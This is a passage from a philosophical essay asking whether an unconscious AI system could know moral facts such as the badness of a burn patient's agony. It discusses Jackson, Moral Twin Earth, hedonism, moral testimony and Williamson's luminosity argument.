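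A worse problem is that the evidence may conflict. An hour after the pain stops, a patient may say he would give up anything to avoid it, and a year later he may say that he should have stayed awake for his brother. The first answer draws on a fresher memory of the pain, but fear may distort it. Railton admits that giving people information can disturb the interests we want to measure. Neither the system, with more records, nor the nurse, with her memory of one scald, could tell which answer reflected the right kind of vividness.

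The reply also doesn't explain why the facts about Lonnie's body make clear liquids good for him, if the adviser's wants don't. A hedonist naturalist would answer that the liquids make him feel better, but that would make value depend on experience again.

### Jackson's moral functionalism

Jackson has an argument that moral properties must be descriptive properties, whatever we later find them to be. It begins with supervenience, the claim that there can be no moral difference without a descriptive one. If two burn patients were alike in every descriptive respect, down to their memories and their brothers' travel plans, it could not be right to sedate one and wrong to sedate the other. The argument then goes as follows:

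1. Take every possible wrong act and write down all its descriptive features. Call the features of the first act N₁, those of the second N₂, and so on.
2. By supervenience, any act with exactly the features in N₁ is wrong, and the same goes for N₂ and the rest.
3. Let N be the property of having N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on through the list. Necessarily, every wrong act has N, and every act with N is wrong.
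4. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are the same property.
5. Therefore, wrongness is N.

Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. Every triangle necessarily has three angles and three sides, but these seem to be different properties. Critics also object that an endless list joined by "or" isn't a real property. Jackson replies that baldness may consist of an endless list of ways for hair to cover a head, yet we can still recognise bald people.

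Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the system can derive a value from a scan alone, because Jackson's descriptive facts include facts about what people feel. If experiences aren't physical, the patient and his zombie twin could be physically identical and differ in how badly off they are, so the system would still need psychophysical laws to infer what the patient feels from the scan.

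The argument also doesn't identify N. To do that, Jackson starts with commonplaces about morality, such as "If a state is bad, there is a reason to end it" and "A cruel person enjoys causing bad states." He replaces the moral words with variables to get "If a state is *x*, there is a *y* to end it", "A *z* person enjoys causing *x* states", and so on. Together, these sentences describe a network of roles. Badness is whatever property fills the *x* role when suitable properties fill all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with "water", where the role is to fall as rain and flow in rivers, and H2O turns out to be what fills that role.

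Jackson counts only the commonplaces of mature folk morality, which people would reach by removing inconsistencies and arguing out their disagreements. He uses this to answer Moore. Moral questions seem open, on his view, because we don't yet know what mature folk morality will contain.

The system can collect the moral commonplaces from our books, but it would also have to predict how the argument over them would end and find out which properties fill the roles they describe. If "agony is bad" survived into mature folk morality, it would be true partly because of what "bad" means, and the system could learn this bridge premise as a child learns that bachelors are unmarried. The conclusion of the system's argument about the patient would then follow from the meanings of the words, though still not from the argument's form alone.

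The system only has to predict the outcome of moral debate, even though experience probably affects that outcome, since people who have been in pain draw on that experience when they argue. The greater difficulty is that moral views may never converge, in which case, Jackson concedes, his theory leads to relativism. And if a "mature" morality is one reached by good deliberation, the system must already know which kinds of deliberation are good.

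### Moral Twin Earth

A well-known objection to Boyd adapts a story by Hilary Putnam. On a distant planet, the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". When one of them fills a glass and says "This is water", he is right. He means XYZ, because that is the substance that has shaped his people's use of the word.

In 1991 Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, blame and guide action, but a different property regulates their use. Suppose total well-being regulates our use of "right" and consent regulates theirs. At the burn patient's bed, our doctors say it is right to sedate him although he can't consent, and theirs say it is wrong. On the causal theory, the two groups are talking about different properties and could both be correct. But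 they seem to disagree about what is right, so the causal theory seems false.

This matters because the system was relying on the causal theory to find out which property to study. If it discovered that a community called things good mainly when they pleased the king, it shouldn't conclude that pleasing the king is good. Boyd considers a similar case, the divine right of kings. He replies that talk of rights could serve the kings only because, in other contexts, it had a real connection with what ordinary people needed.

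Other replies concern the doctors. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who accept that the two groups don't really disagree. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the original story leaves out too much and is less convincing with the details filled in. It also proposes that the last "ought" before an action expresses an attitude. The doctors would then conflict over what to do, even if their other moral words named different properties. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their reading of the case against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain it away.

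*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* points out that Boyd requires both a causal connection and that people's use of a term tend towards the truth about the property. Both groups of doctors might then refer to the same thing even if one group is badly wrong about it. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends a different kind of naturalism, which goes back to Aristotle. On that view, what makes something good depends on what kind of thing it is, so a good tennis player can be a bad father.

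*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) makes a larger concession. We let chemists tell us what water is, but we let scientists tell us what is good only if our moral theories make their findings relevant. So moral inquiry has to discover which properties matter normatively, not just which ones best explain our behaviour. This seems right, and it means the system would have to do moral philosophy as well as brain science. It couldn't identify goodness just by tracing what causes people to say "good".

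### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit thought that normative facts are too different from natural facts to be identical with them. Natural facts concern what the world contains and what causes what, while normative facts concern what matters and what we have reason to do. Parfit thought that no natural fact could turn out to be the fact that there is a reason to relieve the burn patient, just as no metal could turn out to be Tuesday.

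Railton would answer that moral facts typically give people reasons but needn't give them to everyone. Richard Joyce objects that a fact which gave some people no reason to act wouldn't be a moral fact as we understand the term. Mark Schroeder instead tries to show that reasons are themselves natural. Roughly, he thinks someone has a reason to do something if it would help satisfy one of their desires. On this view, the patient has a reason to want sedation, but a doctor seems to have no reason to provide it if doing so wouldn't serve any of the doctor's own desires.

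The sense that two things are too different to be identical is not very reliable. Many people have it about agony and brain activity, but materialists identify the two anyway. Parfit also argued that if a moral claim and a natural claim contained the same information, calling them equivalent would be trivial, and it clearly isn't. But "water is H2O" tells us something important even though both terms name the same substance, so this argument adds little to Moore's.

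### If naturalism is false

Some philosophers reject naturalism but still believe in moral truth. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) discusses Russ Shafer-Landau and T. M. Scanlon as defenders of non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are neither natural nor supernatural. Non-naturalists typically think we know moral principles by intuition and reflection. In that case, no brain scan could establish that agony is bad, but the system might not need one. If moral reflection is like mathematics, as Chalmers supposed in the case of his Vulcans, an unconscious reasoner could be very good at it. But if the intuition that agony is bad depends on having suffered, the system would have to rely on other people's intuitions.

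Constructivists think moral truths depend on what people would accept, for example in a fair agreement. The system would then have to predict what people would accept, a task similar to the prediction Jackson's theory requires. In some versions, moral truths follow from principles that every rational agent has to accept, and the system could look for those principles in its own reasoning.

Error theorists such as Joyce think there are no moral facts. Joyce argues that moral judgments imply that everyone has certain reasons, whatever they want, and that if all facts are natural, no fact gives everyone such reasons. If he is right, the nurse doesn't know that agony is bad either, because there is no such fact to know. The system would be no worse off than she is, but it couldn't derive moral facts from physical ones.

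Premise 4 could therefore still hold if naturalism fails, unless error theory is true. But the bridge premise would come from reflection or agreement, and the system would use the physical facts only to work out where to apply it.

### Reading morality from human brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded LessWrong, once expected a superintelligence to work out morality from nothing. He later decided this was incoherent, because a mind with no idea what "right" means can't tell which procedure would be likely to discover what is right. It needs a starting point, and he thinks human brains are the only place in the physical universe where our morality is recorded. A machine could scan the brains or study their effects, such as people's writing.

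The obvious objection is that this would show what people value rather than what is valuable. A scan of a slaveholder's brain might show that he was content to own slaves. Yudkowsky could reply that brains also contain the standards people use to criticise what they value, and that some slaveholders used those standards to recognise that slavery was wrong. He also denies that things are right because our brains approve of them. If a drug made everyone enjoy the burn patient's suffering, it would still be bad by the standards we have now.

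*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's work, says that someone's idealised responses might either track independent moral facts or be what makes something a moral fact. The post's author is unsure whether the resulting objection applies to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If the responses only track the facts, even our best standards could be wrong, and a machine that had learned them all would share the error without noticing. But the nurse also has only these standards to start from, and feeling pain wouldn't show her whether all her other standards were correct.

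### If value doesn't rest on experience

Premise 1 is that what is good or bad depends at least partly on conscious states. This need not hold for every creature on Railton's account, because he allows wants to be unconscious. A being without experiences could have wants that an informed adviser endorsed, and things could go well or badly for it. Premise 1 may therefore be false as a claim about all value, but it remains true of the burn patient, who badly wants an experience to stop. The system would have to find out how much he wants this, and how much he would still want it if he fully understood the alternative. Its lack of experience would matter mainly in cases where few people had been through both the experience and the alternative.

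If Boyd's list of goods is right, a reasoner's lack of experience matters for some goods and not for others. If the man said before the tube went in that he wanted to be awake for his family, the system can read this in his notes and respect his control over his own life without knowing what being in control feels like. Love is harder because experience may be part of the good. The visit may be good for him partly because of what it is like to hear his brother's voice. A reasoner that overlooked this might count two people as friends because they regularly exchanged favours, although neither felt any warmth towards the other.

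Some philosophers, following Kant, think that rational agency, the capacity to choose ends and pursue them, matters most. The system might have this capacity, and so have a first-hand example of something valuable, though it can never have one of pain. It could object to the man's agony because the agony stops him from thinking, and because he has made relief one of his ends. But agony that left his reasoning intact would still be bad for him, and agony is bad for a newborn, who has not yet chosen any ends. An account based only on agency seems to leave out most of what is wrong with being burned.

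The system therefore has the weakest claim to moral knowledge if agony is bad simply because of how it feels, regardless of what the man wants or what the agony stops him from doing.

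## Whether value can be known only by feeling it

Some hedonists hold that agony is bad simply because of how it feels, and that people learn this by feeling it. Ethical hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette combine this view with naturalistic moral realism. They look for moral facts by introspection, whereas Boyd looks for them in history and Railton in the wants of an informed adviser. If Sinhababu and Rawlette are right, the nurse who scalded her arm observed a moral fact, something the system has never done.

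### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Sinhababu (2023), in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues from three premises:

- R1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
- R2. Introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
- R3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. The same reasoning applies to displeasure and badness, which is the part of the argument relevant to the ward.

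R1 is a definition. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, its reliability is 95.4%, and someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a 95.4% chance of being true. We can't measure the reliability of a source of moral beliefs by comparing its answers with the moral truth, because that truth is what we are trying to find. Sinhababu proposes checking how well the source does on other subjects, whether it produces contradictions, and whether its history would make reliability a coincidence.

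Sinhababu argues in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that most sources of moral belief are unreliable because they lead people to contradict each other. When two people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, for example, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks this worth avenging, and it forms part of a happy ending. Sinhababu adds that people have disagreed just as deeply about slavery, the treatment of animals, gender roles, and even genocide, which much of the ancient world could regard as a duty.

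Some of this disagreement might be about non-moral facts. Sinhababu replies that the non-moral beliefs are often rationalisations, since people who already think that men should rule women find it easy to believe that women are less rational. Sinhababu also thinks that each of us should believe our own moral beliefs contain many errors, because people's moral beliefs generally do, just as someone who has never seen her appendix should believe she has one because people generally do.

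He thinks other ways of reaching moral beliefs are no better. Adjusting our judgements and principles until they fit together won't help if too many of them were wrong to begin with. Intuition may be reliable in mathematics without being reliable about morality, just as we can trust a gambler about most things but not about the next spin of the roulette wheel. And evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

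The argument from disagreement is less decisive than it looks, because disagreement only limits how reliable a process can be. If people split evenly over whether slavery is permissible, the process behind their answers was wrong half the time. If they split 90 to 10, it was wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, and we can't tell which from the split alone. Sinhababu admits that he can't say exactly how much disagreement the argument needs. How reliable a process appears also depends on which beliefs we attribute to it. He treats moral intuition as one broad process, in which feelings such as guilt, disgust and admiration produce moral beliefs. But if sympathy leads people to condemn torture and loyalty leads them to excuse conquest, the errors caused by loyalty are little evidence about how reliable sympathy is.

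Introspection, in R2, means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like. It can be accurate about a dream even though the dream is wrong about the world. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that the experience is bright, and someone listening to a drum can notice that the experience is loud. Sinhababu thinks that people notice that pleasure is good in the same way, by attending to it. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again.

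People make mistakes about the details of their experiences, but Sinhababu points out that even Schwitzgebel, one of the strongest sceptics about introspection, accepts that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. Evolution probably favoured accurate introspection, because creatures that misjudged their experiences would have formed worse beliefs about their surroundings. Sinhababu attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad to guilt or disgust, which he counts among the unreliable sources of belief. He compares trusting introspection about goodness, because it is accurate about loudness, with Galileo's use of the telescope. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on earth, so there was reason to trust it when it showed moons around Jupiter.

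### Rawlette's definition

Rawlette makes a bolder claim in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), that certain feelings are good or bad by definition. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, quotes her statement that "intrinsic goodness and badness just are felt qualities". Intrinsic goodness is the goodness something has in itself, apart from its effects. Joe Carlsmith, who criticises the view in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs how a child with no idea of goodness might acquire the concept. She notices a feeling that hot baths and biscuits both give her and forms a concept of it, just as she forms a concept of red when she first sees something red. This is her concept of goodness, and she gets the concept of badness from pain.

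To support this, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. The scientist has words for the colours, sounds and smells, but she can describe two remaining qualities only by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette infers that nobody can describe these feelings accurately without evaluating them, so "is" and "ought" overlap here. The inference is open to doubt, because we also call some notes high and some pains sharp without meaning it literally. "Bad" in "feels bad" may likewise be the most convenient word for a feeling rather than a judgement about it.

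Moore would object that we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that "good" is ambiguous. A torturer's enjoyment may be bad overall because of what it leads him to do, so the question is open if "good" means good overall. But if someone claimed that agony was intrinsically good in every way, we would wonder whether he was talking about agony. Sinhababu disagrees, because he thinks someone can understand the words and still deny that pleasure is good. He treats the identity of pleasure and goodness as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O.

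Either view would supply the bridge premise "agony is bad". Rawlette holds that it is true because of what "bad" means, and Sinhababu holds that the nurse can confirm it by paying attention to how her scald feels.

But both views seem to exclude the system. On Rawlette's account, it has no concept of badness of its own, because it has never had the feeling the concept comes from. Sinhababu thinks that without feelings such as hope and guilt, we would find goodness and rightness as hard to understand as yellow is for someone who has never experienced it. He discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a machine lets a woman born blind feel the colours of surfaces through her skin. She can correctly call a tomato red, but Smith compares her to people who use the word "right" without understanding it. The system, with its scanner, would be in much the same position. Even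 if it had the concept of badness, it would have no pain to introspect, and under R3 there is no other independent source of moral knowledge.

### Feeling bad and being bad

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that pleasures share a distinctive feel and that we are directly acquainted with it. He thinks this adds another descriptive fact but doesn't close the is-ought gap. In a dialogue he invents, a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, agrees with a hedonist that pleasure feels good and that he can't be wrong about how it feels. But the nihilist has accepted only a description of the experience. Calling pleasure good means that there is reason to bring it about, and he hasn't agreed to that. The pain scientist on the ward could likewise agree that agony feels bad without agreeing that there is reason to prevent it.

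The objection is most damaging if goodness is non-natural. Suppose goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure. Baths would feel the same, and we would still believe that pleasure was good. So noticing how pleasure feels can't tell us which things are good. Introspection can detect brightness because brightness is part of what it is like to see yellow. Non-natural goodness isn't part of what any experience is like, so a hedonist can't reply that introspection also detects the goodness itself. The comparison with Galileo fails for the same reason. A telescope that works on distant ships should work on distant moons, but we wouldn't expect it to show who owns them.

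Rawlette and Sinhababu are naturalists, so they can answer that there is no second property for introspection to miss. If badness is the unpleasantness of agony, anyone who detects one detects the other. Carlsmith replies that this answer depends entirely on the claim that the two are identical, which introspection doesn't reveal. Similarly, a man who drinks water can't taste that it is H2O.

In Carlsmith's main example, Phoebe has firmly refused to enter a machine that would give her a somewhat more pleasant life of illusions. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this and is sure that it is wrong. He is also sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep the belief about the bath and give up the one about Phoebe, because he is directly acquainted only with the pleasure. Wendell asks why that matters, and the hedonist says that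 goodness is pleasantness by definition. When Wendell asks how he could know that, the hedonist refers him to a chapter of Rawlette's book.

The chapter may be right, but Wendell would have to assess it as philosophy, because paying closer attention to his bath can't show him how he acquired his concept of goodness. The system could also read the chapter, and never having had an experience like Wendell's would be a smaller handicap than the hedonists suggest.

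Sinhababu has a separate argument that goodness is pleasure. He analyses "good" as what should please every possible being that has moral feelings, such as hope and horror. He thinks these feelings represent the world, as sights and sounds do, so he takes "should" to be about their accuracy. A picture is accurate if it looks like its subject, and "vroom" is accurate if it sounds like a car. If moral feelings also represent things by resembling them, a pleasant feeling like hope accurately represents pleasure, whoever has it. Pleasure is therefore what should please every such being, which is what he takes "good" to mean.

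The doubtful step is using resemblance as the standard of accuracy. A thermometer can be accurate about heat without resembling it, and fear of a cliff can be accurate even though the cliff has no feelings for the fear to resemble. Sinhababu prefers resemblance largely because the other naturalistic standards he considers would make different things good for different beings. An error theorist could agree with him about those standards and conclude that nothing is universally good. His argument for resemblance is about how representation works, so nobody can check it by feeling pain.

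The hedonists can still appeal to what agony is like for the person in it. The feeling seems to justify the wish to make it stop, so the wish doesn't seem like a hiccup or a compulsion. A sceptic will say that introspection finds only an unpleasant feeling and a strong urge to end it. Rawlette cites Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whom leprosy had left unable to feel injuries. The devices' warning signals didn't stop the patients from hurting themselves. When Brand's team made the device cause pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, the patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to feel bad to work. But a nihilist could have predicted the same result from the urge alone.

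It is hard to say whether the sense of justification adds anything. Revenge also seems justified to people who want it, and Sinhababu has to say they are mistaken. He can point out that revenge concerns the outside world, while the sufferer judges only her own experience. But "there is reason to stop this" is a claim about what people should do, and he says that introspection doesn't produce beliefs about which actions are right. Carlsmith is probably right that acquaintance with agony doesn't establish the bridge premise, though it may explain why people find the premise so hard to doubt.

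Carlsmith does take seriously a related idea, which he calls the mystery view. If experiences are non-physical, it is hard to explain how they could cause us to talk about them, and just as hard to explain how non-natural goodness could cause us to talk about goodness. Perhaps both problems have a solution that nobody understands yet. He thinks this view would support Wendell's beliefs about Phoebe and about the bath equally. It might also apply to our knowledge of mathematics, so it gives feeling no special role.

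### Other people's pain

Even if introspection showed the nurse that her own pain was bad, she couldn't introspect the burn patient's pain. Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that hedonism could lead to egoism, even to a version in which a person should at each moment seek only that moment's pleasure.

Sinhababu answers that identical experiences have identical intrinsic properties. If someone else has exactly the nurse's experience of a lemon, his experience is bright too, and if the patient has exactly the pain she had, his pain is also bad. Badness also doesn't become a matter of opinion because it is in someone's mind. Anyone who denied that her pain was bad would be mistaken, as would anyone who denied that her experience of the lemon was bright.

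This would make badness objective and put it in other people's experiences as well as her own. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to do anything about theirs. The music in a stranger's headphones may be very loud in his experience, which may give him a reason to turn it down, but it gives nobody else a reason to cover their ears. Rawlette replies that pain doesn't seem to concern only the person who has it. When she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to, and the feeling doesn't specify who should act. She also argues that a person is probably just a series of connected experiences, so there is no good reason to care about one's own future pain and ignore someone else's. Sinhababu instead appeals to the meaning of "better", which he thinks implies that an action is better, in that respect, if it helps bring about a better state of affairs.

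The reply that depends most on having been in pain is also the weakest, because someone who badly wants help may easily mistake her wish for other people's obligation. The system can assess the other replies as well as the nurse can. So even if the hedonists are right, the only premise it can't observe for itself is that agony is bad. It may be able to argue from "bad" to "ought".

### Taking people's word for it

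People who have been in agony often say how bad it was. If the nurse knows from her scald that agony is bad, the system can learn it from her, much as the staff learned from the pharmacist that morphine relieves pain. It would be using a borrowed concept of badness, but like the porter with the labelled poison, it doesn't need to make the discovery itself if it believes the right people.

Sinhababu calls trusting other people about morality "dependently" reliable, meaning that it produces true beliefs only if what they say is true, so R3 doesn't rule it out. The system will also have read claims that slavery is natural, so it must decide which moral claims to trust. It can use Sinhababu's own argument to do so, since following the argument doesn't require feelings. The system can collect records of moral disagreement, compare people's reports of loudness with the sounds that reached their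 ears, and study why introspection evolved. If Sinhababu is right, it will find that people are unreliable about most moral questions but reliable about the badness of their own pain.

More reports may help the system less than expected. If everyone in pain mistakes a strong urge to end it for knowledge that it is bad, asking more people won't correct the error. The stoical patients' low ratings raised the same problem. Nearly everyone who says that agony is bad has also heard others say it, so the system has to estimate how much of the belief comes from introspection and how much from upbringing. It could learn most from people whose introspection conflicts with their upbringing, such as a woman whose parents taught her to despise comfort and who changed her mind during a painful illness.

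Another objection is that there is something wrong with taking moral beliefs from other people at all. Nobody would find it strange if a junior doctor asked the pharmacist how much morphine is safe and believed his answer. But if she asked him whether it is wrong to let a patient suffer to save money, and believed that it is wrong only because he said so, many people would think that something had gone badly wrong with her. Philosophers call relying on someone's word in this way pure moral deference, and those who think there is a general problem with it are called pessimists about moral testimony. In *Moral testimony*, Zhuang counts Robert Hopkins, Sarah McGrath and Alison Hills among the pessimists.

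Hopkins considers two explanations of the problem with moral testimony. Either testimony can't give people moral knowledge, or it can but some further rule forbids them to rely on it, such as a requirement to grasp the grounds of their moral beliefs for themselves. Hopkins prefers the second explanation, which doesn't count against the system having moral knowledge. His rule, like Hills's objection, concerns moral understanding.

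McGrath's worry is more threatening to the system. Zhuang cites her 2009 paper *The puzzle of pure moral deference* for the point that we may have no reliable way to identify moral experts. We can test rain forecasters by waiting to see whether it rains, but it is hard to think of a similar test for ethics. The system would have this difficulty with most moral questions, including whether to sedate the burn patient before his brother's visit. If the hedonists were right, experts on agony would be much easier to find, because anyone who had been in agony would be one. But the system would then have to rely on the claim that feeling agony reveals its badness, which Carlsmith denies. It can't be more confident in its experts than it is in that claim, unless it has some other reason to trust them.

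McGrath has also presented moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, it should be as reasonable to learn them from experts as to learn chemistry from chemists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. The junior doctor can see for herself that it is wrong to let a patient suffer in order to save money, so it is odd that she needs to ask. But if people learn that agony is bad by feeling it, the system is not their peer on that question, and it has reason to defer to them, as a blind man has reason to ask what colour the traffic light is.

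Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) rejects pessimism altogether and argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. Everyday cases give her view some support. For example, a doctor who can't stand a rude patient may sensibly ask a colleague whether she is treating him fairly, and believe the answer. Several critics of pessimism say that the features that bother us about moral deference also bother us in some non-moral cases. Max Lewis (2020) replies that none of these features, alone or together, explains every troubling case of moral deference.

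Even if Lewis is right that moral deference is especially troubling, that wouldn't show that people who defer lack knowledge. Most people would say that the junior doctor now knows that it is wrong to let the patient suffer. They are troubled that she had to ask, because it suggests that she lacks sympathy or hasn't thought about her work. The system does lack sympathy, and someone might reasonably not want it as a colleague. But this is a criticism of its character or understanding, and it could have both faults and still know that agony is bad.

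One proposal does point to a difference in knowledge between the nurse and the system. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) tentatively suggests that true moral testimony might give people knowledge even though false moral testimony never justifies a false belief, because someone who hears false moral testimony always has other evidence against it. If everyone told the nurse that burning people was harmless fun, her memory of being scalded would be evidence against it. The system would have only the screams, the scans and the struggling, and it would need a bridge premise to treat any of them as evidence that burning people was wrong. A mind that has never felt anything may therefore be easier to mislead about morality, although in our world most of what it has heard about agony is true.

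### A universe without reports

Imagine a universe with our laws of physics where animals like rats and octopuses have evolved, but none with language, so no creature has ever reported an experience. An unconscious reasoner as capable as the one on the ward comes into existence there by chance and can scan every brain.

Suppose a rat burns its back in a hot spring. The reasoner can observe the damaged skin and the firing nerves, and can predict that the rat will stop eating, protect its back, and choose water containing a painkiller. But it has much less reason than the system on the ward to suspect that the rat feels anything, because it has no reports of experience to explain. If materialism is true, the reasoner's theory already includes the physical process that is the rat's pain, but the reasoner has no obvious reason to single out that process from the rest of the rat's biology.

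How much it could learn about value depends on what value is.

| What value is | What the reasoner could still derive | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| What a fully informed self would want (Railton) | What each animal would want if it knew more, so far as this makes sense for a rat | A reason to call these things good, and not merely wanted |
| A cluster of goods that support one another (Boyd) | Which conditions keep the animals healthy and their groups stable | Any use of "good" for the cluster to regulate |
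| Whatever fills the roles in mature folk morality (Jackson) | Facts about the animals, but not which of them are moral facts | A folk morality |
| A felt quality (Rawlette and Sinhababu) | Which states the animals avoid, and how strongly | The feeling, and anyone who could tell it that the feeling is bad |
| A truth that reason can discover, as in mathematics | Perhaps the basic moral principles | A reason to think that the rat's state is one they apply to |

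On the first two views, the reasoner could know many of the facts we call moral without knowing that they were moral. It might describe exactly what would make the rat's life go better and be no more interested in that than in the shape of the hot spring. The reasoner would do best on the last view, if reason can reach moral principles unaided. Even then, it could make little use of a principle such as "relieve suffering" if it had never found any reason to believe that suffering exists.

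Now suppose this universe also contains people who talk about what to do but never about what anything feels like. They say that a burned man who screams must have morphine, and they punish anyone who burns him on purpose. The reasoner could learn that their rule applies to people in a certain brain state. If it found the same state in a silent man with a tube in his throat, it could conclude that he must have morphine too. It would be right, without believing that he felt anything. But it would have trouble with a patient who groans and flinches under an anaesthetic that has removed the pain, because it wouldn't know whether the rule was about the flinching or about something the flinching usually indicates.

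Suppose instead that people describe their experiences in detail but have no words for "bad" or "ought". They say that burns hurt, that the feeling is intensely unpleasant and that they want it to stop. According to Rawlette, the reasoner has heard everything it needs, because "intensely unpleasant" means "intrinsically bad". According to Carlsmith, it has heard only more descriptive facts and still needs a premise that links them to value. If he is right, the reasoner has to learn from us both that people suffer and that suffering is bad.

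The nurse also learned a great deal from other people, including how to treat burns and probably that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's. If she had grown up alone in the silent universe and scalded her arm, she would know what pain was like and, if the hedonists are right, that it was bad. She would still have to work out for herself that the rat could be in a similar state. Her own experience would give her one starting point for moral knowledge, while the reasoner would have none unless reason alone could supply it.

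The system on the ward had to be told that pain is bad, but it can now go beyond what people told it. It might find that a rare nerve injury puts patients who can't speak into the same state as the worst burns do, and conclude that something very bad is happening to them. The staff would learn this from the system, because nobody would ever have reported it.

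## Certainty, competence and understanding

Suppose the system told the staff that patients with the rare nerve injury were in agony. A doctor might object that she is sure of her own pain when she feels it, but a machine that has never felt pain can't be sure of anyone's. Her objection assumes that people can't be wrong about being in pain, and that this makes them better judges of other people's pain.

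### How certain a sufferer can be

Philosophers call a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that hardly any conditions are luminous, and that even pain, which seems an obvious example, is not. His argument concerns someone who wakes up freezing and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) defends this argument.

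The same argument applies to pain. Suppose the burn patient wakes in severe pain at six in the morning, and a painkiller relieves it very gradually until it is gone by noon, 21.6 million milliseconds later. All morning he concentrates on whether he is in pain, so whenever he is in a position to know that he is, he knows it.

1. He is in pain at six o'clock.
2. Whenever he is in pain, he knows that he is.
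3. If he knows at one moment that he is in pain, he is still in pain a millisecond later.
4. He is not in pain at noon.

By lines 1 and 2, he knows at six o'clock that he is in pain. By line 3, he is still in pain a millisecond later, so by line 2 he knows it then too. Repeating these steps all morning implies that he is in pain at noon, which contradicts line 4. Lines 1 and 4 only describe the case, so line 2 or line 3 must be false. Williamson rejects line 2, the line that luminosity implies in this case.

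His critics usually reject line 3. It looks like the premise of the heap puzzle, that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. Williamson supports it with the idea that people know something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong. Srinivasan imagines someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but who is really seeing a screen that a prankster has put up to show rain. This isn't knowledge, because the person would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, in the last millisecond of his pain, the patient could easily have gone on believing that he was in pain just after it stopped.

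Selim Berker objects that the patient's belief might end at exactly the same moment as his pain. Srinivasan replies that one lucky match isn't enough for knowledge. Human beliefs don't track feelings that precisely, so in some very similar case the patient would still have believed he was in pain just after it stopped. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) thinks Williamson relies on the wrong version of the requirement that knowledge be safe from error, and that the right version might be compatible with luminosity.

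Even if Williamson is right, his argument shows only that the burn patient can fail to know he is in pain when the pain has almost faded. At six o'clock, when the pain is at its worst, his state is nothing like a painless one, so he can know that he is in pain.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) questions whether people's beliefs about their own experiences are correct. His wife sometimes remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He examines his feelings and finds no anger, but he is usually wrong, because she can judge his mood better from his face than he can by introspection. He also thinks that people overestimate how much of what they see is clear at any one moment. Someone who stares straight ahead while slowly bringing a playing card in from the side has to move it almost to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen.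 People don't notice this in everyday life, perhaps because they move their eyes to whatever they are wondering about.

Schwitzgebel grants that some experiences are too obvious to get wrong in ordinary circumstances, such as the experience of red when looking at something bright red in good light or, as Sinhababu noted, serious pain. But he thinks judgements about them are no more secure than the judgement that there is a chair underneath you. A neurosurgeon with complete control of your brain might make you judge that you were seeing red when you had no experience of red, or that you were in agony when you weren't. This is far-fetched, but certainty is supposed to leave no room for doubt, so it isn't clear that anyone has it even about their own pain.

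The story about the dishes also shows that an observer can judge a feeling better than the person who has it. Schwitzgebel's wife has been angry herself, which may have helped her learn what angry faces look like, but that evening she judged his mood from his face.

Even if the burn patient is certain that he is in agony, he can't tell anyone, so the people treating him have to treat him without being certain that he is.

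### What certainty is worth

Suppose that giving the man the drug has a cost of 1, in side effects and nursing time, and that relieving agony is worth 10 on the same scale. If he isn't in agony, the drug does him no good. If *p* is the probability that he is in agony, the expected gain from giving the drug is:

10*p* − 1

The expected gain is positive whenever *p* is above 10%. It is 8.5 at 95% and 9 at 100%, so the staff should give him the drug in either case. If the system is also only 95% sure that agony is bad, the probability that he is in a bad state drops to about 90% and the expected gain to about 8, so the staff should still give him the drug.

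On the same figures, if the probability of agony is 95%, an adviser who could always tell whether the man was in agony would save the cost of the drug in the other 5% of cases. That benefit is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per patient, one two-hundredth of the value of relieving agony. Certainty is worth most near the 10% threshold, where giving the drug and withholding it have the same expected value. At that threshold, the adviser would add 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 per patient.

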